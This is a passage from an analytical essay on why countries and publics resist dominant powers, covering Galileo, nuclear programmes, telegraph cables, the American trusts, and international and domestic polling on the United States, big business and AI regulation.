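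European transport ministers still approved the development of Galileo, a satellite navigation system, in March 2002. Three months earlier, the French president, Jacques Chirac, had warned that without such projects Europe would become a vassal, first in science and technology and then in industry. Galileo began offering services in 2016, after long delays and the collapse of a plan for private companies to share its cost, which came to more than €10 billion.

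Washington did give Europe some cause for complaint. In December 2001 the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, warned European defence ministers in a letter that Galileo's signals could interfere with a new military GPS signal. Some Europeans saw this as an attempt to kill the project. But the letter came almost three years after the Commission proposed Galileo, so it can't have been the project's original cause. In 2004 the two sides agreed on compatible signals.

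Galileo is the hardest of the four cases to explain by the access-denial hypothesis. The United States had not cut Europe off from GPS, and the service was improving when Europe decided to replace it. Europe objected mainly to depending on a system that the US military controlled.

However, the Commission also expected Galileo to create jobs and win European companies a share of the receiver market. Brooks and Wohlforth would ask whether Europe would have built it even if the United States had been weaker. The business case might have justified part of the system, but Galileo also includes an encrypted signal that only authorised government users can receive, which makes little sense as a commercial product. Governments wanted it for times when jamming or a US government decision meant they could not rely on someone else's service.

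Europe soon became the holder. After Britain voted to leave the European Union, the EU excluded British companies from work on Galileo's encrypted signal. Britain had helped pay for Galileo, and its government reacted angrily. In 2018 it set aside £92 million to design a British system, but abandoned the idea in 2020. A friendly holder's refusal had again led to plans for self-reliance, but the cost was too high for one medium-sized country.

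### Friendly and hostile holders

Countries responded differently to the American monopoly on atomic weapons, so American power alone can't explain their responses. The Soviet Union started work on a bomb before the United States had one and continued regardless of what Washington offered. Britain hoped for cooperation and didn't decide to build its own bomb until 1947, and Canada never built one.

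Satellite navigation followed a similar pattern, in which rivals seem to build their own systems as soon as they can, while allies wait longer and many never build one. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite of its own system in 1982, during the Cold War. Europe waited until the late 1990s to pursue its own system, Galileo, and then made it compatible with GPS. Australia and Canada have never built a global system.

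Allies of a country that controls a technology get protection that its rivals do not, so its character may not be the only thing that reassures them. The United States promised to defend Canada and most of Western Europe, and it might have reconsidered if they had opposed it, a risk the Soviet Union did not face.

A better comparison is the Soviet Union's treatment of China, in which a dictatorship refused one of its own allies. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb and the information to make one, but it withdrew the offer in June 1959. China carried on alone and code-named its first bomb 596, after the year and month of the refusal. It tested the bomb in October 1964.

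Britain and China reacted in much the same way to broken promises from very different governments. Both had begun work on a bomb before they were refused help, and China's leaders had decided on a weapons programme in 1955. Two cases can't prove that the type of government is irrelevant, but communist China was no more willing than democratic Britain to depend permanently on an ally's bomb.

Refusing to export a technology may affect a rival differently from an ally. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) argues that changes in Western controls on computer exports produced corresponding changes in Soviet technology policy. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to copy the design of IBM's most successful computers. But it had been building its own since about 1950 and already regarded the United States as an enemy, so the controls could influence which computers it built without changing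 that view. France, as an ally, had more trust in the United States to lose.

### A monopoly that caused little resistance

All four cases are famous because someone resisted. Historians rarely write about a monopoly that nobody minded, so a collection of well-known cases will make resistance look more common than it is, and can also exaggerate the importance of a cause.

Famous cases of resistance to a technology's single holder cannot show on their own whether refusing access causes resistance. Suppose that 100 technologies have had a single holder, and others resisted in ten cases. Suppose also that the holder had refused someone access in nine of those ten cases and in 80 of the 90 cases without resistance. Resistance would then have occurred in 9 of the 89 cases with a refusal, or about 10%, and in 1 of the 11 cases without one, or about 9%, so refusal would have made almost no difference.

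From the 1870s, a few private companies, mostly based in London, owned most of the submarine telegraph cables that connected Europe with Asia, Australia and South America. Yet Tworek describes the first few decades as a time of cooperation and acquiescence. The German government had so little interest in cables that it did not help a company run by the Siemens brothers compete with the largest cable group in the 1870s.

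The companies had already been dominant for twenty years when German attitudes changed in the 1890s. By then Germany had acquired colonies, and its leaders wanted it to be a world power. British conduct also gave them reasons to worry. In the late 1890s, after ten years of negotiations, Britain refused to let a German-American cable land on its territory, so the cable had to go through the Azores. Britain then censored telegrams from South Africa during the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, which alarmed both the French and the Germans.

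British dominance began before the resentment, so it can't by itself explain when the resentment began. It could still have been a necessary condition, because Britain couldn't have censored the messages without controlling the route. Germany had also become more dependent, because acquiring colonies gave it more need to send messages overseas.

Germans also misjudged the cable companies, counting the cables as British when many of the companies were multinational, often with American owners. Tworek points out that the British government controlled the landing rights, not the cables themselves. German officials nevertheless became convinced that Britain was using the network to spy on Germany and damage its reputation. They subsidised a wireless network to connect Germany to its colonies without British cables, and during the First World War they planned a worldwide one. By then they had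 better evidence for their fears, because British ships had cut Germany's Atlantic cables at the start of the war.

Even this case has a selection problem. Tworek wrote about the decades without resistance because Germany resisted later, and a monopoly that never met resistance would have given her less to explain. A proper test would start from a list of technologies dominated by one country or company, chosen without regard to whether resistance followed.

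### Refusal and possession compared

The cases are too few and too carefully chosen for the share with each outcome to mean much, but they can show whether refusal is necessary or sufficient for self-reliance.

| | Built an alternative | Did not build one |
|---|---|---|
| The holder refused access | Germany (wireless), Britain and France (atomic bombs), France (computers) | Canada (atomic bombs), Britain (satellite navigation) |
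| The holder allowed access | Europe (Galileo), Britain and West Germany (computers) | Canada and Australia (satellite navigation), Germany until the 1890s (cables) |

Countries did not have to be refused a technology to build their own, and refusal did not always lead them to build one. Europe built Galileo while it had full use of the civilian GPS signal, and Canada did not build a bomb although American law had denied it nuclear information. Means and ambition better explain which countries built alternatives. Britain and France had both in the 1940s and 1950s, while Canada had the means to build a bomb but little wish to. Britain wanted its own navigation satellites in 2018 but decided it could not justify the expense.

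Refusal did affect timing and politics. It gave supporters of a national programme an example to point to, and a government that had already lost access no longer risked losing it by building an alternative. The Kaiser's conference and Telefunken both followed soon after Marconi's refusals, and the McMahon Act removed the main alternative to a British bomb. But refusal also showed that the holder had been able to deny access all along, as the American order of June 2026 did.

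Governments that had been refused access to a technology, or had merely imagined a refusal, rarely went back to complete dependence, even after the holder restored access. France kept Plan Calcul after the compromise of 1966, and the United States forced Marconi out seven years after he opened his stations. This suggests that the holder's conduct was not the only cause of resistance. Part of the reason may be that the employees and companies in a national programme have an interest in keeping it going.

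In 1958 the United States amended its law and resumed atomic cooperation with Britain. Britain kept its own warheads, but in 1960 it gave up its long-range missile in favour of an American one, Skybolt. In 1962 the United States cancelled Skybolt because of its cost and poor test results. President Kennedy agreed to sell Britain the Polaris missile instead, and offered it to France on similar terms. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, accepted. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, refused, partly because France did not yet have the submarines or warheads to use it, and partly because he wanted a force that no other country could control.

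## The American trusts and the argument over size and conduct

Between about 1870 and 1914, Americans who depended on large companies took their complaints to legislatures and courts, where they argued about whether the trouble was the companies' size or their behaviour. Unlike de Gaulle, who could refuse an American missile because France was able to build its own, a Kansas farmer could not replace the only railway near his farm, but he could vote. The companies had no armies, so the fear of invasion that makes alliances hard to interpret is absent from this case.

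### From railways to trusts

Farmers fought the railways first. New branch lines reached isolated farms in the 1870s and 1880s, and farmers who had made most of what they used began to buy supplies and sell more of their crops. They also became dependent on distant markets, as Langlois explains in *Antitrust* (2016). On the Great Plains, transport could cost up to half a crop's sale price.

Railways competed for long journeys between big cities, but a farm on a branch line usually had only one railway and had to pay its prices, so the railways charged more for short journeys. In 1905 it apparently cost twice as much to send goods from San Francisco to Salt Lake City as to New York. Economists have long defended such prices as efficient, since a railway must recover the huge cost of its tracks from some of its customers.

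Economic harm explains part of the farmers' anger. Freight rates were falling, but more slowly than crop prices, and populism was most successful in places such as Kansas and Nebraska, where transport made up a large part of farmers' costs. But farmers also had troubles that the railways did not cause. Prices in 1896 were about 60% of their 1868 level, which made old debts harder to repay, and import tariffs had the same effect as a 10% tax on exports. Some of the hostility to large companies may have been anger at hard times and government policy.

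Farmers called banks, land speculators and railways "monopolies" whether or not they had competitors. The historian Robert Wiebe, whom Langlois quotes, thought the word "connoted power and impersonality" and that farmers used it to express a fear of losing local autonomy, which is close to the structural explanation. Langlois himself thinks the struggle was mainly about who got the money.

Standard Oil gave people a clearer reason to complain about conduct. In 1872 its head, John D. Rockefeller, joined other refiners and three railways in a secret scheme called the South Improvement Company. The railways would raise their rates but give the members a partial refund, plus a payment for oil that their competitors shipped. Oil producers found out and refused to sell to the members, and Pennsylvania cancelled the company's charter. By then Rockefeller had used the threat of higher freight costs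 to buy almost every other refinery in Cleveland. His methods had helped create his power, so later critics of Standard Oil could object to its conduct or its power.

In 1882 the owners of about 40 oil companies handed their shares to nine trustees, who ran the companies as one business. This was the first of the trusts, and sugar, whisky and lead producers soon copied it. Lawyers later replaced the trusts with holding companies, but the public kept calling any dominant firm a trust.

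States had already tried to control railway rates. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1877, but in 1886 it barred states from setting rates for journeys that crossed their borders. Congress created a federal railway regulator the following year. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the railways wanted this regulator to protect them from the states and from price wars with one another. Langlois reports that most scholars now see the regulator as the result of a bargain that also involved the populists. A new regulation is an imperfect measure of backlash, because the companies it covers may have asked for it.

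The Sherman Act of 1890 made it a crime to monopolise trade or to combine to restrain it. Only one senator voted against the act. Its sponsor, John Sherman, told the Senate that a country that would not accept a king should not accept a king who controlled the necessities of life. But the act did not specify whether a company could break the law just by becoming dominant.

The Sherman Antitrust Act did little at first to stop companies from growing. In 1895 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a sugar company that controlled over 90% of American refining. The historian Naomi Lamoreaux found that more than 1,800 manufacturing firms disappeared into mergers between 1895 and 1904. The largest merger created U.S. Steel, which made about two-thirds of the country's steel when it began in 1901.

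### Good trusts and the danger of size

Theodore Roosevelt, who became president that year, thought large companies were a natural result of modern industry. "We draw the line against misconduct, not against wealth," he told Congress in 1902. He sued a railway combination that J. P. Morgan had helped create, but during the financial panic of 1907 he let U.S. Steel buy a competitor. He considered U.S. Steel a good trust because its leaders cooperated with his investigators.

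Somebody has to decide which trusts are good, and the companies have an interest in that decision. George Perkins, a director of U.S. Steel, was one of the main organisers and funders of Roosevelt's 1912 campaign. He may have sincerely believed in regulation, but Roosevelt's opponents could reasonably ask whether a company was considered good because of its conduct or only because it was friendly with the president.

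Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, thought size was itself dangerous. He told a federal commission in 1915 that great corporations threatened democracy because a benevolent absolutism was still an absolutism. Pettit makes the same argument about the kindly master. Brandeis also doubted that the trusts were efficient. He believed most had grown by buying or crushing their competitors, and few could survive under fair rules.

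Roosevelt and Brandeis disagreed less than their slogans suggested, because both wanted to limit unchecked power. Roosevelt would have strengthened the government with a federal commission able to control even well-behaved trusts, so he was not relying on their good character. Brandeis wanted to make companies smaller and to outlaw the unfair methods they had used to grow.

Brandeis advised the Democratic candidate, Woodrow Wilson, in the 1912 election. Wilson warned that the trusts would end up controlling any commission that was supposed to control them. Voters had four main choices:

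| Candidate | Remedy | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Woodrow Wilson, Democrat | Restore competition by outlawing the methods that created monopolies | 42% |
| Theodore Roosevelt, Progressive | Accept large companies but supervise them through a federal commission | 27% |
| William Howard Taft, Republican | Prosecute trusts under the Sherman Act | 23% |
| Eugene Debs, Socialist | Take them into public ownership | 6% |

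Wilson's victory does not show that voters agreed with Brandeis. Roosevelt had left the Republicans and split their vote with Taft, and Wilson received fewer votes than the losing Democrat had four years earlier. Many people voted out of party loyalty or because of the tariff. Most women could not vote, and Southern states kept most black citizens from voting. Hostility to uncontrolled trusts does seem to have been widespread, though, since none of the four candidates defended them.

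Wilson did not follow either plan closely. In 1914 he signed one law against particular business practices and another that created the Federal Trade Commission, an agency similar to the one Roosevelt had wanted. Brandeis had helped persuade him to accept the commission.

### Three court rulings

Judges had to answer the question Congress had left open. In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil to split into 34 companies. It held that the Sherman Act forbade only unreasonable restraints of trade, and relied heavily on how Standard had absorbed and excluded its competitors. By then the company's share of American refining had already fallen from about 90% to about two-thirds, but between 1902 and 1904 the journalist Ida Tarbell had told millions of Americans how Rockefeller built the company's dominance.

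U.S. Steel had treated its competitors much better. Its chairman invited them to dinners where they agreed to keep prices steady, but he stopped before the government sued in 1911, and several of them spoke well of the company in court. In 1920 the Supreme Court ruled for U.S. Steel by four votes to three. Brandeis, by then a justice, took no part because he had already condemned the company in public. The Court said that neither "mere size" nor "the existence of unexerted power" was an offence. Friedman makes much the same argument against Pettit, that a person who never misuses power has wronged nobody.

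In 1945 a federal appeals court took Brandeis's side in its ruling against Alcoa, which sold more than 90% of the new aluminium ingot in the United States. The court held that Alcoa had an illegal monopoly even if its profits were moderate. Judge Learned Hand wrote in the opinion that Congress "did not condone 'good trusts' and condemn 'bad' ones; it forbade all." He thought Congress had acted partly because of "the helplessness of the individual" before large concentrations of capital.

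But Hand made an exception for a company that had become the only survivor through superior skill. In his view, Alcoa did not qualify because it had kept adding capacity before any competitor could enter. Conduct still mattered in later cases, because the Supreme Court required proof that a company had gained or kept its monopoly deliberately, and not just by having a better product. These rulings interpreted what Congress had prohibited, so they are poor evidence of what the public resented.

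### What people read about big business

Scientific opinion polls began only in the 1930s, so the historian Louis Galambos and his co-author Barbara Barrow Spence studied earlier attitudes through eleven magazines for farmers, trade unionists, Congregational clergymen and engineers, published between 1880 and 1940. According to *The Public Image of Big Business in America, 1880-1940* (1976), a review of their book, the first three groups were largely neutral towards the trusts in the 1880s but in the 1890s blamed giant companies for their economic troubles and loss of status. They politely applauded Roosevelt's lawsuits, but their hostility gradually faded. After the First World War the magazines wrote about "firms" instead of "monsters", and even the Depression did not revive the earlier hostility.

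Galambos explained his method in an earlier article on farm papers, *The Agrarian Image of the Large Corporation, 1879–1920* (1968). His team read the January and July issues for each year, skipping only fiction and advertisements. They scored every item that mentioned a very large company as favourable, unfavourable, neutral or evenly divided. When they scored four issues a second time, the index of agreement was 0.96, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

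The farm papers discussed laws, lawsuits and other responses more often in years when they were more hostile. The correlation was 0.74 in the Midwest and 0.89 in the South. This is some reason to think that hostile articles reflected the same feelings as political action, although editors may have used them to encourage it.

A simple structural explanation does not fit these results well, because hostility declined over the decades in which companies became much larger. The Sherman Act seems to have had a calming effect. In the late 1880s, the farm papers had connected a rapidly growing number of industries with big business, but after the act that number fell and the papers went back to writing mostly about railways. Since the act had barely reduced the companies' power, farmers may have been responding to the promise that someone would now control it.

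The article found that farm income also influenced attitudes but could not explain the decline on its own. The engineers, who were comfortably off, never became hostile, although they dealt with the same companies as everyone else. That supports the harm explanation, but many engineers also worked for big companies and probably saw them from the inside.

Magazines are an indirect measure of public opinion. A farmer who hated the trusts might have cancelled his subscription when his paper became friendlier to them, and the scores would have shown opinion softening even though his had not changed.

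### Distrust of big business, approval of companies

Polls later showed, more clearly than magazines could, that Americans distrusted "big business" even though they approved of many of the firms that belonged to it. *The Confidence Gap* (1983), by the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset and the political scientist William Schneider, found this pattern in decades of surveys. Lipset, Schneider and Ulmer disagreed in print about the book's political implications. Lipset and Schneider said the public wanted more "social responsibility on the part of powerful institutions". On this reading, people expected powerful companies to behave better but did not necessarily want them to lose their power.

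People may think of lobbying when they hear "big business" and of something they bought when they hear a company's name. If so, both answers could be sincere.

Public opinion of individual companies still moves separately from opinion of large companies as a group. In early 2026, the Harris Poll asked 18,523 Americans to rate well-known companies they were familiar with. Stagwell reports that more than half of the 100 most visible companies, including Meta, improved their reputations, while Microsoft's score fell. A few months later, confidence in large technology companies as a group was down to 20%, from 32% in 2020, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*. The share of Americans with very little or no confidence in them rose from 32% to 41% in one year.

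Americans seem to view businesses very differently when Gallup mentions size in the question. In August 2026, 95% had a positive view of small business and 35% had a positive view of big business, down from 58% in 2012 (Gallup's *Big Business* has the full series). But small businesses differ from big ones in more than size, and many respondents probably pictured a shop whose owner they knew.

General gloom about American institutions explains some of the low confidence in big business, though it can't explain why confidence in small business has held up. Party affiliation also explains some of it. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), 31% of Republicans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in big business, but only 8% of Democrats did. People in both parties are subject to the same companies, so the companies' power alone can't explain that gap.

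### How scandals change opinion

The accounting scandals at Enron and other companies are a useful test, because Americans learned about serious misconduct in 2001 and 2002 without any comparable jump in the size of American business. Gallup had asked about business before the scandals and kept asking afterwards:

| Share of Americans | Before the scandals | Mid-2002 | 2004 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
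| Calling big business the biggest threat to the country, ahead of government and labour | 22% (October 2000) | 38% | 27% | 37% (December 2025) |
| Saying government regulates business too little | 17% (September 2001) | 33% | 24% | 36% (September 2026) |
| With a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in big business | 28% (June 2001) | 20% | 24% | 17% (June 2026) |

Opinion turned sharply against business, then recovered much of the way within about two years. Harm from a falling stock market and recession job losses may have added to the effect of the misconduct. Still, the speed of the change is much easier to explain by conduct than by power.

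In Gallup's *More Americans Now View Big Business as Threat*, 50% of respondents thought the solution was tougher standards for large corporations, while 48% thought it was getting rid of executives who broke the law. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts, that same month.

The latest figures show about as much hostility to big business as those of 2002, but it built up more slowly. The share calling big business the biggest threat rose from 26% in 2016 to 37% in 2025. Gallup's *Perceived Threat From Big Business Growing* attributes the change to Democrats and independents, since Republicans' answers hardly moved. When Gallup added "big technology" to the choices for a separate online sample, 32% picked it and 20% picked big business. In January 2026, 74% of Americans were dissatisfied with the size and influence of major corporations, up from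 48% in 2001. That question comes closest to testing the structural explanation, although people may dislike what companies do with their influence more than the influence itself.

In *Billionaire Backlash*, the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue that scandals can turn distrust of large companies into regulation. Most people, they say, hold opinions about these companies that they rarely act on, which they call latent opinion. Lobbyists usually win because few voters are paying attention. A scandal makes voters pay attention, and politicians who already wanted a law can then get it passed. According to a review of the book in *California Review of Books*, this requires that people are angry, that they can understand who has been harmed, and that the latent opinion already exists.

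Culpepper and Lee first noticed the pattern in the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crash. According to Prospect, they found that the crash alone was not enough to produce strong regulation. In April 2010 the government accused Goldman Sachs of misleading investors about a mortgage investment, and Dodd-Frank became law three months later. The House of Representatives had already passed a version the previous December, so the accusation can at most have helped the bill through the Senate or made it stricter.

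The book's other cases include Samsung in South Korea, Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data in Britain, and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The Volkswagen scandal led to billions in fines, criminal prosecutions and renewed scrutiny of emissions rules, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. Karpf, who reviewed the book, found the historical and international evidence strong and emphasised that the scandals with the greatest effect did not fit existing party divisions.

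Case studies of scandals cannot show how often regulation passes without one, or how many scandals lead to nothing. Matt Grossmann, who interviewed both men for Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, said public concern has a mixed record of producing new policy, especially in the United States. Latent opinion is also easy to find after a scandal. A fairer test would measure it beforehand and then check whether similar misconduct led to more regulation where distrust had been greater.

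### Whether size supplies the distrust

Culpepper and Lee's theory suggests that a company's power makes people uneasy and its conduct prompts them to act. Standard Oil is a good example, because it dominated oil refining for about thirty years and the government broke it up only after Tarbell had publicised its methods. The current investigations of AI companies could uncover conduct that also prompts people to act.

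Size probably also makes a scandal worse. If a local garage falsified emissions tests, few people outside the town would hear about it. Volkswagen did it in about 11 million cars. But cheating on that scale also causes more pollution, so people may react more strongly because of the greater harm rather than because they resent a powerful company.

The theory's weaker claim is that power produces the underlying distrust. More than a fifth of Americans already called big business the biggest threat in 2000, before Enron's collapse and after years of prosperity. That distrust could come from size, but it could equally be left over from earlier scandals. The share was still five points higher in 2004 than before Enron, which suggests that misconduct can leave some distrust behind after the anger has passed.

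The middle of the twentieth century is harder to explain. General Motors and U.S. Steel were enormous in 1951, when University of Michigan researchers found that only 10% of Americans thought the bad aspects of big business outweighed the good. The historian Richard Hofstadter attributed the decline of the antitrust movement partly to prosperity and partly to the growth of unions and government, which had become strong enough to stand up to large companies. Prosperity would support the harm explanation, while the growth of unions and government would support the structural one, because it put a check on the companies' power. If unions and government made General Motors acceptable, AI companies have less protection from resentment because, as Sun pointed out, most office workers have no union.

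## Surveys of opinion about leading countries

A new American president can change the country's foreign policy within months, but its power stays almost the same. If foreigners resent American power itself, their opinion of the country should hardly change when a new president takes office.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people abroad about the United States since 2002. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) adds interviews with 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026.

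### Four changes of president

The table gives the percentage of people with a favourable opinion of the United States in the only five countries with figures from just before and just after each of the last four changes of president. All five are American allies.

| | 2008 (Bush) | 2009 (Obama) | 2016 (Obama) | 2017 (Trump) | 2020 (Trump) | 2021 (Biden) | 2024 (Biden) | 2025 (Trump) | 2026 (Trump) |
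|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 42 | 74 | 64 | 46 | 31 | 65 | 46 | 36 | 27 |
| Germany | 31 | 64 | 56 | 35 | 26 | 59 | 49 | 33 | 27 |
| Spain | 33 | 58 | 59 | 31 | 40 | 62 | 48 | 31 | 30 |
| United Kingdom | 53 | 69 | 61 | 50 | 41 | 64 | 54 | 50 | 41 |
| Japan | 50 | 60 | 71 | 57 | 42 | 71 | 70 | 55 | 50 |
| Average | 42 | 65 | 62 | 44 | 36 | 64 | 53 | 41 | 35 |

Opinion of the United States rose in all five countries when Obama and Biden took office, and fell in all five both times Trump took office. The average swing was 21 points. The largest was 28 points, when Biden replaced Trump, and the smallest was 12 points, when Trump replaced Biden, though opinion fell another 6 points the following year. American power did not change nearly enough to explain these swings. The financial crisis had weakened the American economy by 2009, which might have softened resentment,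 but the pandemic had also weakened it in 2020, when opinion was very low.

The 2020 figures are also a poor baseline because many people abroad thought the United States had handled the pandemic badly. In France, Germany and Britain, opinion had already recovered by an average of 14 points that autumn, nearly half of the total rise, before Biden took office.

Confidence in the presidents changed even more. Pew Research Center's *America's Image Abroad Rebounds With Transition From Trump to Biden* (2021) found that across 12 countries, a median of 17% had confidence in Trump in 2020 and 75% in Biden a year later. In France the figure rose from 11% to 74%, according to The Republic's *Polls* (2021). Western Europeans also rated Obama far above Bush, whose final ratings were about the same as Trump's in 2026 or a little lower.

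For recent years, Pew Research Center's *International views of the U.S. and its president are increasingly correlated* (2026) covers 20 countries, including several in Africa and Latin America. Their averages follow the same pattern:

| Year and president | Confidence in the president | Favourable to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, Trump | 24% | 50% |
| 2019, Trump | 33% | 54% |
| 2023, Biden | 55% | 62% |
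| 2024, Biden | 48% | 57% |
| 2025, Trump | 34% | 46% |
| 2026, Trump | 27% | 40% |

Pew also asked about Trump in 2024, when he held no office. On average, about 30% of people in the same 20 countries had confidence in him, compared with 34% in early 2025, just after he regained the presidency. Gaining power did not immediately lower people's confidence in him. But they had already seen him as president, and Pew asked whether he would do the right thing, which they could answer without considering how much power he had.

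### Changes under the same president

Opinion can also swing sharply while the president stays the same. Between summer 2002 and March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, favourable opinion fell from 63% to 31% in France, 61% to 25% in Germany, 70% to 33% in Italy and 75% to 49% in Britain. The average fall of 33 points was larger than the average change at any of the four handovers. By May, after the Iraqi government had collapsed, opinion had recovered by an average of 20 points.

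In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how much of the world's communications the American government could intercept. Within a year, the share of people who thought the government respected Americans' freedoms fell from 81% to 58% in Germany and from 76% to 51% in Brazil. Favourable opinion of the United States fell much less, by 2 points in Germany and 8 in Brazil. The government's conduct explains why opinion fell when it did, but people had also learned that the government had more power over them than they had realised.

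People in the same country can react to American power in opposite ways. In 2026, 96% of Jewish Israelis had a favourable opinion of the United States, but only 19% of Arab Israelis did. The share of Nigerian Muslims with a favourable opinion fell from 73% to 36% in one year, while 82% of Nigerian Christians were favourable. This pattern fits Shapiro's example of the playground bully.

The structural explanation can account for some of this, because a president who ignores allies and international institutions removes some of the checks on American power. Canadians seem to have reacted as Ikenberry's theory predicts. The share who called the United States a reliable partner fell from 83% in 2022 to 35% in 2026, and in Sweden it fell from 83% to 31%. Richard Wike, who directs Pew's international surveys, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that people see the United States more negatively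 when it acts on its own.

But the removal of checks does not explain why opinion improved elsewhere. Hungarians, whose government had been friendly to Trump, were more likely to call the United States reliable in 2026 than in 2022. People also object to Trump as a person. According to Axios' *Global poll* (2025), 80% of people in a 24-country Pew survey considered him arrogant, 65% dangerous, and 28% honest.

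In ten European countries in 2026, a median of 85% of people disapproved of Trump's tariffs, and the same median share disapproved of his handling of Greenland, the Danish territory he wanted to acquire. The harm explanation fits the reaction to the tariffs, which could cost a Spaniard or a Pole money, but the threat to Greenland did not harm them directly. They may have disliked the bullying, or worried about what else a country that made such threats could do to them.

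### Hostility under popular presidents

Even a popular president did not guarantee goodwill towards the United States. In 2009, when Obama was new in office and very popular in Western Europe, about a third of people in the five countries did not have a favourable opinion of the United States. In Turkey, the share with a favourable opinion was 12% in Bush's last year and 15% in Obama's first, and it never exceeded 29% in Pew's surveys during Obama's presidency. In Greece, the share was higher under Trump in 2019 (54%) than under Obama in 2016 (38%).

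Some of the hostility that remains under a popular president may be resentment of American power, but it also reflects local politics and reactions to other things that stay the same when the president changes, such as American culture, the economic system and past wars. The remaining hostility is therefore closer to an upper limit on resentment of power than to a measure of it.

Another Pew question, closer to the structural complaint, asks whether the United States takes into account the interests of countries like the respondent's. In Spain, 18% thought it did under Bush in 2007 and 20% under Obama in 2009, although favourable opinion of the United States had risen by more than 20 points. In France the share rose from 11% to 34%. Many Spanish and French people evidently liked Obama's America without believing that it considered their interests. In Germany the share doubled from 27% to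 54%.

Many people who think the United States interferes in other countries still like it. In 2026, 77% of Kenyans and 79% of Nigerians said the United States interferes a great deal or a fair amount, but 63% in each country had a favourable opinion of it. People who hold both views may think the interference helps them or mainly affects others.

These surveys also cannot show whether American presidents cause such large swings in opinion because they have so much power. To test this, Pew would have to track opinion of a much weaker country through similar changes of leader.

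### What America does and what it is

*Anti-Americanisms in World Politics* (2007), edited by the political scientists Katzenstein and Keohane, distinguishes between people who dislike what the United States does and people who dislike what it is. It also distinguishes between opinion, which changes as people learn more, and bias, which leads people to reject information that does not fit what they already believe. In a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, one of the editors said that opinion could change readily if policy changed, but bias would not.

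They described four main types of anti-Americanism:

- liberal, from people who share American ideals and accuse the United States of betraying them
- social, from people who prefer a more generous welfare state and object to practices such as the death penalty
- sovereign-nationalist, from people who want to protect their country's independence and dignity
- radical, from people who think American values and institutions make the country a force for harm.

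Only the sovereign-nationalist type is close to the structural explanation. People who dislike what America is may dislike its power, but they may equally dislike its values or type of government, which belong to the character explanation. Their article for the Hoover Institution also notes that French anti-Americanism is older than the United States. It can't have begun as resentment of American power, which hardly existed then.

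Keohane said in Princeton University's *Book uncovers layers of anti-U.S. sentiment* (2007) that the number of people who disliked the United States for what it did had risen dramatically over the previous five years, a period that included the invasion of Iraq. He and Katzenstein concluded that the polls mostly reflected opinion about American policy, and that American conservatives overestimated how much foreigners resented American power. Katzenstein warned that some of the hostility had little to do with the United States, because politicians used anti-Americanism to win or keep office.

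Keohane mainly worried that negative opinion would eventually harden into distrust and bias, so that even a better policy would win little goodwill. Pew's later surveys suggest this did not happen in the five countries after eight years of Bush or after Trump's first term. Average favourable opinion recovered to 65% in 2009 and 64% in 2021. Bias could plausibly explain why opinion stayed hostile in Turkey, but Turks may also have disliked policies that Bush and Obama shared.

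Opinion of the United States may be harder to restore after Trump's second term. In 2017, 71% of South Koreans who lacked confidence in Trump still had a favourable opinion of the country. By 2026, 68% of those who lacked confidence in him had an unfavourable one. Among Poles who lacked confidence in him, favourable opinion fell from 70% to 31%. Across 23 countries, Pew found that the median correlation between people's views of the United States and of its president rose from 0.31 in 2017 to 0.55 in 2026, where 1 would be a perfect match.

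The 20-country averages show a similar change. Between 2019 and 2023, confidence in the president rose by 23 points, but favourable opinion of the country rose by only 8. Between 2024 and 2026, confidence fell by 21 points and favourable opinion fell by 18. People used to blame the president much more than the country, and now they judge the two together, perhaps because Americans elected Trump again after seeing him in office. Foreigners may therefore see him as more representative of the country than they did in 2017.

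This could mean that distrust of Trump has become distrust of the United States and will outlast him, or that a more popular president will quickly improve the country's image. A quick recovery has a precedent in Western Europe, where views of Bush and of the United States were also fairly closely related between 2003 and 2005, but the relationship weakened and opinion recovered under Obama.

### Comparing the United States with China

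Canadians have come to view China, a leading country that is not a democracy, more favourably than the United States. In 2023, 57% of Canadians had a favourable opinion of the United States and 14% had a favourable opinion of China. In 2026, the figures were 33% for the United States and 44% for China, according to a summary of Pew's results by Hiru News. China had the same leader and type of government throughout, and it was certainly no weaker. Canadians may have liked China better because the United States had started to look worse, so opinion of one leading country can depend on how people see the other.

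Opinion of China also varies among its neighbours. Wike and colleagues found that more people trusted Trump than the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Japan (25% to 7%), India (39% to 25%) and the Philippines (68% to 50%), all of which have territorial disputes with China. This fits balance-of-threat theory, but far more people trusted Xi than Trump in Thailand (53% to 19%) and Malaysia (66% to 13%), and Malaysia also has a territorial dispute with China. Proximity and territorial disputes therefore do not fully explain which leader people trust more.

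People can distrust the leader of a less powerful country as much as the leader of a dominant one. Russia has a much smaller economy than the United States, but only 15% of Germans had confidence in Vladimir Putin, about the same as the 16% who had confidence in Trump. Germans' distrust of Putin probably has more to do with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its proximity to Germany than with Russia's overall power.

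### Trust over AI

Polls about AI also compare countries that differ in both power and character. For *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China.

The EU has the least AI computing power of the three and is trusted the most, as the structural explanation would predict. But that explanation would also predict that people trust China more than the United States, because China has much less computing power, and they trust it less. The character explanation fits the whole ranking better, assuming that people prefer democracies to a one-party state and believe that the EU cares more about regulation than the United States does.

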